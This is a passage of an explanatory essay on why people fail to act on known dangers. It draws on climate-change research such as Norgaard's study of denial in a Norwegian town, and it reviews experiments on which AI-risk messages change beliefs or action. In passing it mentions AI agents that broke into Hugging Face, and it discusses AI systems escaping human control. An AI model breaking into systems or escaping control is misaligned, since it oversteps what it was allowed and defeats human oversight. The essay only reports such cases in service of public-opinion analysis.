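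People in Bygdaby often talked about the odd weather and linked it to climate change. One man told Norgaard he wasn't concerned and a couple of people raised doubts, but she met nobody who dismissed the problem. Even so, climate change didn't come up at the strategy meetings she attended, including those of environmental groups. Residents did not write to newspapers about it, pressure politicians or use less fossil fuel, according to the University of Oregon's page on her book about the town.

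An American who does nothing about climate change may be poor, overworked or doubtful about the science. Those explanations are weaker in Norway, which is rich, well educated and keen on newspapers. Norgaard concluded that people in Bygdaby were in what Stanley Cohen calls implicatory denial, and that they kept it up together. As Norgaard explains in *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an extract from the book, people learn from those around them what to ignore, much as they learn good manners. She takes this idea from the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel. In Bygdaby it worked in several ways:

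- People mostly talked about local matters and the past. It was more normal to discuss what had happened in the town 200 years earlier than what might happen in 20 years' time.
- People valued optimism and self-control, which left little room for saying that the future frightened them.
- People had stock replies that made the problem someone else's, such as "Norway is a little land". Newspapers often pointed out that the United States produced a quarter of the world's emissions, though the difference per person was much smaller.
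- The government argued that building gas power stations and pumping more oil would help the climate, because gas was cleaner than coal and Norwegian oil was cleaner than other countries' oil.

Norgaard calls this denial "socially organized", but nobody has to plan it. Each person follows the ordinary rules of polite conversation, so the townspeople never discuss what they might do. This differs from pluralistic ignorance, because Bygdaby's residents complained to each other about the missing snow and so knew that their neighbours had noticed it.

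Norgaard admits that she can't prove denial. She chose interviewees partly for how well they could express themselves, and one of them suggested an explanation that doesn't involve denial. Many people think they can't do anything about the problem, and they are right that 14,000 Norwegians can't cool the planet by themselves.

She also argues that silence served Norwegians' interests, since oil had made the country rich. Norway tripled its production of oil and gas in about ten years, while the share of Norwegians who were very worried about global warming fell from 40 per cent in 1989 to under 10 per cent in 2001. The timing fits her argument, but Americans also became somewhat less worried over those years, and Bygdaby's interests were mixed. Its residents shared in the oil wealth, but its hotels, shops and taxi drivers lost money when the snow failed.

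The office where Denise works as a school-bus dispatcher may treat AI in a similar way. She and her colleagues joke about the chatbot's mistakes, but nobody asks who should control the companies that make it. People have stock replies about AI too, such as the argument that a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one does. Norgaard would probably call this a claim to virtue, a phrase she takes from Robert Jay Lifton's work on Nazi doctors who described killing prisoners as compassion. But a convenient claim can still be true, and gas does produce less carbon dioxide than coal. Anyone who rejects such an argument therefore has to show what is wrong with it.

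### Is climate change too far away?

Campaigners often blame inaction on the psychological distance of climate change, an idea that draws on construal-level theory.

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the research and finds that most people already think climate change is happening now and close by. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it feel closer doesn't reliably make them do more. According to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the review covered 27 opinion polls and 30 studies of attempts to change how distant climate change feels, which had very little effect.

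However, people can feel that a danger is close and still think it is more likely to affect others. AlphaGalileo's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* describes an analysis of 83 studies with more than 70,000 participants in 17 countries. About 65 per cent of participants thought climate change was less likely to affect them than to affect others. The only two studies without this pattern were of farmers in China and South Korea who had already suffered from climate change.

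Magnus Bergquist, one of the researchers, calls this a bias, but some of it may be accurate. The gap was widest when people compared themselves with others in general, such as fellow citizens or all of humanity, and in countries where the climate risk is lower. A Swede, for example, is probably right to think that climate change threatens her less than it threatens the average person on Earth.

This kind of comparison could comfort people only if they expected a disaster that would not kill everyone. Denise, for example, might think that AI will mostly take other people's jobs. The wider lesson is discouraging for campaigners, because a story that makes an AI catastrophe feel closer may not change people's behaviour. In the experiments in which people wrote themselves into a disaster, the stories also changed feelings of closeness more reliably than views about policy.

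### Worry and attention

If Elke Weber is right that people have a finite pool of worry, concern about climate change should fall when another worry grows. It did fall after the 2008 recession. The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because it gave almost everyone a large new worry within a few weeks.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to people's own families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Although the country was still in a fairly strict lockdown, 55 per cent said climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future and 33 per cent said COVID-19.

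But people talked about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent in the year to February 2020 to 0.064 per cent over the next six months.

Evensen and colleagues asked how serious people thought climate change was, which is closer to belief than to worry. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked about worry itself in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. This is some of the best evidence against Weber's hypothesis, and Weber was one of the paper's co-authors. An early summary of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), reports that when a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate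 change tended to rise too. Worrying about one threat may make people worry more about another, or a bad month may make them anxious about everything.

Other evidence comes from Twitter. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* finds that people tweeted less about the climate when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. It presents this as support for Weber's hypothesis, but the number of tweets measures attention rather than worry. A later study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), provides stronger evidence because it measures the emotions expressed in tweets. It finds that tweets about the climate expressed less fear and anxiety during COVID-19 surges, most clearly in 2020. However, the people who kept tweeting about the climate may have been calmer than the people who stopped. Surveys that follow the same people over time avoid that problem.

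Agar and Vilaça argue that fear of Skynet distracts people from climate change, and they support this by quoting Weber on people's limited attention. If the argument is about attention rather than worry, they could be partly right. News about AI may take up space that climate change used to have, even if nobody becomes less worried about the climate.

A poll that lets voters choose two top issues measures attention more than worry, and AI may be easier to displace from voters' attention than climate change was in 2020. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a permanent worry for more people since the recession, and fear of AI catastrophe has had less time to become established.

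### Getting used to it

People can also stop noticing a danger because it changes slowly. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) studied 2.18 billion tweets from the continental United States. It compared each county's weekly temperatures with the average for the same week between 1981 and 1990, then counted tweets about the weather.

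When a cold season was unusually cold, people at first tweeted more about the weather. After a county had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, the increase disappeared. People seemed to be comparing the weather with what they remembered from two to eight years earlier. They got used to humid heat even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

People stopped remarking on unusual temperatures, but their mood didn't adapt. Long afterward, even tweets that didn't mention the weather were still gloomier when temperatures were unusual. "Extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it," Moore told UC Davis, her university.

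Moore and colleagues then calculated what Americans would notice if greenhouse gas emissions stayed very high. Temperatures would climb steeply through the century but would usually be only slightly above what people had come to expect. In about a quarter of years, the weather would seem cooler than expected. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study did not test whether getting used to the weather affects what people think about the climate.

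In Bygdaby, some residents compared the weather with the winters of their childhood. One man recalled that people used to arrive by train to fish on the frozen lake, and said the ice hadn't been safe for nearly ten years. Perhaps he noticed the change because ice is either safe to walk on or not. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) finds that people judge the same warming to be more serious when they see yes-or-no data, such as whether a lake froze each year, than when they see average temperatures. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, traces the idea to Princeton residents who missed skating on their lake.

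If people judge AI by a similar memory of two to eight years, today's systems should still amaze them, because someone in 2026 would be comparing them with the systems of 2018 to 2024. Short memories hide slow changes better than fast ones, so they are more likely to keep people from noticing a gradual loss of human influence, in which companies and governments might hand a few more decisions to AI each year without anyone seeing a moment to object. Yes-or-no facts, such as whether a bank still requires a person to approve a loan, could help here too. But the experiments suggest that such data work by creating an illusion of a sudden shift, so a campaigner who used them could make the change look more abrupt than it was.

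### Party loyalty and paid doubt

In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans in the United States told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. In a 2022 Pew survey, 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country.

In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Dan Kahan and his colleagues found that the people who knew the most about science were the most divided over climate change. They measured people's scientific knowledge, skill with numbers and cultural values, such as whether they preferred hierarchy and individual freedom or equality and community. If ignorance caused the division, the most knowledgeable people should have agreed with one another.

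Kahan argues that a mistaken belief about the climate does Denise almost no harm, because her opinion doesn't affect the weather, while disagreeing with her friends could hurt her a lot. She therefore has a reason to believe what they believe, and if she is good with numbers, she will be better at finding arguments for it. The survey can't prove this, since well-informed people on each side may also read different things. But loyalty does seem to affect how people interpret their experiences. Popular Science describes a 2014 study in which people's politics and existing beliefs were better than the temperatures at predicting whether they blamed climate change for a warm winter.

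The political divide over AI is much smaller than the one over climate change. In September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end the human race was 17 points higher than the share of conservatives, while Pew found a 55-point gap between the parties on climate change. The questions differ, but the divide over AI in 2026 looks more like the divide over climate change around 2000 than the one now. If views on AI become a sign of party loyalty, explaining the danger better could drive the parties further apart.

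Companies also worked to make the public doubt climate science. Norgaard points to oil companies that claimed climate change was not happening, and to corporate-funded research centres that produced conflicting findings. In 1998, an American oil industry group drew up a plan that defined success partly as getting ordinary citizens to recognise "uncertainties" in climate science. Such a campaign only has to persuade people that scientists haven't made up their minds, not that the danger is false. These efforts may have helped to divide Americans, but they can't explain the inaction in Bygdaby, where people accepted the science.

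AI has no clear counterpart to the campaign of doubt about climate change. That campaign hid agreement among experts, whereas AI experts don't agree about the risk. The heads of several leading AI companies have also signed a statement that AI could cause extinction, while oil companies never issued a similar warning about their product.

AI companies and investors spend heavily on both sides of the political debate over regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than 100 million dollars to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a group that favours regulation. Opponents of strict laws often argue that regulation would slow innovation or help China. Someone can accept that argument and still think AI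 is dangerous, so it is closer to implicatory denial than to the oil companies' literal denial. These sums don't show whether the spending has changed what the public believes.

### What people think other people want

Americans underestimate how many of their fellow citizens are concerned about climate change and support policies to address it. Gregg Sparkman and his colleagues reported in 2022 that 66 to 80 per cent of Americans were concerned about the climate or supported major policies on it, such as a carbon tax that returns the money to households. On average, people guessed that only 37 to 43 per cent did.

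People tend to guess percentages too near the middle, but that can't fully explain this mistake, because it would pull a guess about a 70 per cent majority down towards 50, and these guesses fell below 50. Americans seem to believe that supporters of climate policy are a minority. According to Grist, van Valkengoed suggests that the myth of distance contributes to this belief, because people who hear that everyone else finds climate change remote will underestimate how much others care. If action looks unpopular, people may not bother to organise and politicians may be slower to pass laws.

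The same comparison would work for AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans said they were concerned about human survival. If Americans guessed that 55 per cent of others shared this concern, the tendency to guess towards the middle could explain the gap. If they guessed 40 per cent, many would be wrongly assuming that they were in a minority.

### Three dangers compared

Many Americans worry about climate change but don't consider it a top political priority. In a 2022 Pew survey, 54 per cent called it a major threat, but it ranked 17th among 21 issues in early 2023 when Pew asked which should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

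| | AI catastrophe | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | None | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Already under way |
| Visibility | People see chatbots and data centres, but not the danger | Tests and fallout until 1963, much less since | Heat, floods and missing snow, though people get used to them |
| Expert agreement | Low | High on the damage, low on the odds | High on the cause, lower on how bad it will get |
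| Who benefits | AI companies and many of the people who use AI | Arms makers, and people who feel safer with the bomb | Fossil fuel producers and nearly everyone who uses energy |
| Party division in the US | Moderate and growing | Limited over the freeze, which about 77% supported | Very wide |
| Available actions | Few, and campaigners disagree about them | Simple demands, such as ending tests or freezing arsenals | Many, but each has a small effect |
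| Worry and priority in the US | 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 6% made AI a top-two issue (2026) | 34% expected a world war within five years and 16% named war as the most urgent problem (1965) | 54% saw a major threat (2022), but it ranked 17th of 21 priorities (2023) |

Climate change has visible effects and strong agreement among scientists, yet Americans still rank it low compared with other issues. AI risk could gain both and stay near the bottom of the ranking. Party division and the actions available to people probably affect the ranking more than visible effects or scientific agreement do.

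Party division affects whether a worried majority can get what it wants. Nuclear freeze measures passed in nine states in 1982, which could hardly have happened without support from both parties' voters. On climate change, by contrast, the United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice as the presidency changed hands.

People also need something to do that they think will work. Weber (2015), in *Climate Change Demands Behavioral Change*, argues that feeling there is little anyone can do stops people from acting, and the campaigners against nuclear weapons stood out for not feeling that way. People at least know what helps with climate change, because a family that insulates its house will burn less fuel. With AI, a campaign that persuaded one company to pause might reduce the danger or hand the lead to a less careful rival.

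The nearest thing to a nuclear freeze for AI may be a requirement that companies meet independent safety standards. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans wanted one, almost certainly including majorities of both parties. A voter could ask her senator for this in one sentence, although she would have to trust someone else to write the standards.

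## Which ways of describing the risk change what people think or do?

Reading about extinction makes people think AI is slightly more capable of causing it, at least for a few minutes. When researchers compare messages, though, warnings about extinction motivate people less than warnings about lost jobs, harm to children or damage to the environment. Researchers know much less about whether any message changes what people do a month later.

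A message can change what people believe, how much they worry, which policies they support or what they do, and it may change one of these without affecting the others.

### Headlines about extinction

Some critics think that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings have this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American, between February and June 2024.

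Some people read five headlines and short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about present harms such as biased decisions, others about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

Reading five alarming headlines in a row about AI catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by only 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

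Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, and the result was close to statistical significance. But the third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from that result suggests any true fall was probably no larger than 0.2 points. People also still rated present harms as more likely than a catastrophe.

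Hoes had no obvious wish to help people who warn of extinction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to her calling their concern "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result.

The experiments measured beliefs right after reading, so they can't rule out other kinds of distraction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people paid less attention to climate change without worrying about it less. Similarly, extinction stories could take up newspaper space or congressional hearings that would otherwise go to biased algorithms, even if no reader's opinion of those algorithms changed.

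### An hour at Harvard

A longer argument may change people's beliefs more, but the evidence for this is weaker. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

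The average rose by only about six points, less than the change in the median suggests. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median moved from "40–60%" to the next range up, "60–80%", which can happen when a few people near the middle change their answers. Most people, 61 per cent, chose the same range both times.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. We would expect this if the arguments were persuasive to people who hadn't heard them before, though the groups are tiny.

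The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of them completed both surveys. By the end they also knew which answer the speaker hoped for, and there was no comparison group to show how much answers would have changed without the talk. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so someone could answer 70 per cent and still expect governments to step in.

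A shorter test has a similar weakness. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had people spend an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 80 per cent more supportive of federal regulation. But he asked people how much their views had changed instead of measuring them before and after, so some may have reported a change out of politeness.

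### Jobs, children and the environment

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which messages would lead people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and weapons of mass destruction, and those about existential risk came last.

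The low score for existential risk doesn't mean people ignore every large disaster, because weapons of mass destruction could also kill millions. A weapon may be easier to understand, since people know what it is for and that a person has to use it.

This method ranks messages well but doesn't measure how well any of them works. A message could rank last and still persuade a quarter of the country, or rank first and persuade nobody. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence could lower the whole theme's score. Mental health did poorly mainly because of one line about an AI therapist.

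Nobody in the study had to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so the theme that was most compelling in the survey may not produce the most letters to Congress. Trippenbach and his co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, which are involved in campaigning and communications, and for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They have practical knowledge of campaigns, but they were also testing the kind of advice that such organisations give.

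*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes a British trial that measured whether people took action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

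The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index compares the harms with one another, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act. The petition figure combines the groups that read about each harm, so it doesn't show how many fewer people signed after reading about extinction. Still, the trial agrees with the American study on extinction, despite using a different method in a different country. This agreement is the best evidence that warning of extinction is a poor way to get the general public to act.

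The two studies' results differ more on jobs, which ranked first in the United States but well behind the environment in Britain. The American researchers didn't test an environmental message, so it might have ranked first there too.

Anger was the only emotion in the British trial that predicted action. That might explain why data centres draw crowds, because people can be angry with a company that wants to build one next to their house. But people who were already inclined to protest may get angry more easily, so making people angry might not make them act.

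### Dates, victims and the order of a message

Even if nearby harms motivate people more, telling them that a harm will arrive soon may not alarm them more. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The groups given the earlier dates were not significantly more alarmed than the group given 2060. An early date may not make a harm feel close if people can't picture it happening to them or don't believe the forecast.

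Telling a story about a particular person may worry people more. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that the most compelling of the stories tested had an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. The researchers think such victims have an effect because they make a story more vivid. But in Trippenbach's survey, plain statements of a tangible risk did better than emotional stories. Both results may be right, since a story could make people more worried without giving them any more reason to act.

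Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) looked at the order in which a message introduces the dangers. The consultancy ran focus groups in July and August in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The argument for safety rules that worked best with both conservatives and liberals began with present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Each step makes the next easier to believe, since a listener who has just heard about a real incident may find a worse one less far-fetched. However, the dials recorded only how people felt while listening.

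Here is how the AI studies compare:

| Study | Comparison | Main outcome | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Random groups, one with no message | Belief | Straight after reading |
| Harvard event | Same people before and after | Belief | Same evening |
| Wilson | None | Self-reported change in worry and policy support | After about three minutes' reading |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages against each other | Which message seems most compelling | While choosing |
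| Social Change Lab | Random groups | Willingness to act, and a petition | By the end of the study |
| Menon and Zhang | Random groups, one with no date | Alarm about jobs | In the same survey |
| Engagious | None | Approval of a message | While listening |

Signing a petition is the only real action measured in these results, and none of them shows an effect that lasted for months. The effects of disaster films were temporary, so these effects may fade too.

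### Fear and a workable response

Researchers have studied frightening messages, or fear appeals, since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people who receive such a message first judge whether the danger is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they judge whether they can do anything that would work. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject.

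In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus. Students who read the more frightening booklets said they were keener to get vaccinated, but weren't much more likely to do it. Some students also received a map showing the health centre and a suggestion to plan when they would go. About 28 per cent of them got the injection, compared with 3 per cent of those who read about the danger without these instructions. The groups were small, but the experiment shows why it matters which outcome researchers measure. If Leventhal's team had only asked students about their intentions, they would have concluded that the scarier booklets worked better and missed the effect of the map and the suggestion to plan.

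In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do something effective, and 0.21 when it didn't. The researchers found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Fear appeals worked better for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for things they must keep doing.

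Gjalt-Jorn Peters and his colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion in 2013. They analysed a much smaller set of experiments that had varied both the threat and the available response, and had measured behaviour. A greater threat changed behaviour only when people thought they had an effective response. Part of the disagreement may arise because Tannenbaum's average includes attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

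An AI warning could therefore frighten people without putting them off, but it would probably work better if it asked them to do one specific thing. An injection protects the person who gets it, though, whereas Denise, the school-bus dispatcher, has little reason to think that writing to her senator would make her any safer.

80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that the public as a whole could have more influence than the AI companies, and suggests actions such as telling friends and colleagues about one's concerns. This closely follows the advice from fear research, but describing a response doesn't make it effective. If people write letters and nothing happens, they may be harder to persuade next time.

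### Dire warnings about the climate

In 2011 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested whether dire messages about climate change can make people doubt it. They had 97 students read an article that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. In a second experiment, with 45 people, the researchers primed some participants to think of the world as fair. After watching a frightening video, these participants were more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

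Feinberg and Willer suggest that dire warnings about global warming can put off people who believe the world is fair, because they find it hard to accept that innocent children will suffer for what others have done. An AI catastrophe would be at least as unfair. But their experiments were small and the effect depended on that belief, so they don't show that dire warnings put most people off.

A far larger study found that the best message depends on what one wants it to do. Madalina Vlasceanu and her colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries:

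- Making climate change feel closer did most for belief, raising it by 2.3 per cent.
- Writing a letter to someone in a future generation did most for policy support, raising it by 2.6 per cent.
- Gloomy, frightening information did most for sharing, raising people's willingness to post about the climate by 12.1 per cent.
- Nothing increased the effort people put into a dull number-spotting task that earned real trees, and several interventions reduced it.

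Frightening people was the best way to get them to post on social media, but they planted the most trees when given no intervention. The interventions took time, so some people may have been tired when they reached the tree-planting task. Even so, the results give reason not to assume that people who share a message about AI extinction will do anything else.

*We Need Better Climate Propaganda*, an opinion article in The New Republic, argues that climate warnings fail to stir people to act because of their wording. It criticizes a major scientific report for blaming "human" activity and saying little about fossil fuel companies, which it says left readers feeling guilty with nobody to oppose. Warnings about AI often say that "humanity" is running a risk, when a few companies are building the most powerful systems. Naming the companies would fit the British finding on anger, though it might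 also make them less willing to cooperate.

### Whether to begin with extinction

People who want strong rules for AI disagree about whether to tell the public plainly that AI could kill everyone or to start with more immediate harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues favour talking about nearer harms, because people already care about them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition that got over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre project in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, and the townspeople had a single local decision to influence.

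The same essay claims that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation. But Trippenbach, who works there, and his co-authors say such concern has held steady at around 60 per cent. Other surveys suggest awareness has risen. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, has repeatedly asked roughly 300 Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 24 per cent in its latest survey. The group admits its method is rough, and the figures can't show whether warnings, chatbots or news reports caused the rise. But they make it hard to argue that talking about extinction has made people less likely to think of AI as a possible cause.

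People on the other side, such as Soares and Yudkowsky, think the danger is so large that only drastic measures would help. Voters are unlikely to accept a halt to advanced AI development because of job losses alone, so someone has to tell them the main reason for it. Events in September 2026 gave this side some encouragement. After a departing Anthropic researcher warned of extinction, worried parents approached a New Jersey congressman at his daughter's hockey game, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*. "The message never broke containment until now," Soares said. One woman who sent friends the researcher's television interview found that some agreed, while others thought she was "the weird friend". These are anecdotes, and the researcher's resignation may have mattered more than his words.

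The audience matters too. ControlAI, a campaign group with a staff of three, used warnings of catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back safety measures, as even the essay against leading with extinction acknowledges. Unlike most voters, politicians have a way to act on the danger.

Some resistance may come from asking people to rank extinction against other problems. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at the 26 per cent of Americans who rejected the 2023 extinction statement. Of these, 36 per cent (about 9 per cent of the public) said other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change. They might have been more willing to agree that the risk deserves attention if the statement hadn't called it a global priority.

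The dispute also raises a question of honesty that experiments can't settle. A campaigner who worries about extinction but talks only about jobs could seem to be hiding her real aim. If she cares about both and says so, she isn't misleading anyone. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that she can mention both, since hearing about one danger doesn't seem to reduce concern about the other. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

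A more serious objection to apocalyptic warnings is that someone may respond with violence. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect had earlier told journalists he believed AI would probably end the human race. He had also posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack. One case can't show how often warnings lead to violence, and a warning may be true even if someone uses it to justify a crime. But the attack does give campaigners a reason to offer frightened people lawful things to do, as researchers who study fear also recommend.

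### Would support won on jobs carry over?

Suppose campaigners persuade Denise that AI threatens her job, and she writes to her senator. Congress then passes a law that pays a year's wages to anyone who loses their job to AI. The law gives Denise what she asked for, but it does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control.

Whether leading with nearer harms would help against catastrophe depends on which measures people end up demanding:

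| Measure | Nearer harm it addresses | Likely effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to replaced workers | Lost income | None |
| Age limits on chatbots | Harm to children | Almost none |
| Ban on a local data centre | Noise and electricity bills | Little, if the company builds elsewhere |
| Independent tests before release | Chatbots that endanger users | Possibly large, if the tests look for dangerous abilities |
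| Legal liability for damage | Many kinds of harm | Some, though no company could pay for an extinction |

Trippenbach and colleagues hope for laws like the last two. They point out that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing and independent audits, which governments could later use against larger dangers. They accept that campaigns might instead achieve only age limits.

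A law that gains support because of one harm can later be extended to others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes how the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful content on social media, helped build support for the Online Safety Act. The government has since extended the Act to AI chatbots. In 2025 California passed a law on chatbot companions and another requiring leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But passing both in the same year doesn't show that concern about chatbots won votes for the other law. The essay calls the overlap between the two kinds of rules its least proven claim.

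The Existential Risk Observatory doubts that a majority yet supports rules aimed specifically at extinction, as opposed to job losses. But in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. Most of the policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, and support for oversight held up under different wordings. If the poll is right, campaigners may not need to win people over on jobs before asking them to support safety rules. They do need voters to care enough about those rules to punish a politician who weakens them, and an opinion poll can't show whether concern about jobs would make voters care that much.

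A direct test would randomly assign people to read a message about jobs, children, extinction or an unrelated topic. A month later, each person could send one free letter to Congress supporting either payments to replaced workers or mandatory tests of dangerous AI systems. If the jobs message increased only the letters about payments, its effect would not have carried over to support for testing. If it produced more letters about testing than the extinction message did, even people who care only about extinction would have a good reason to start with jobs.
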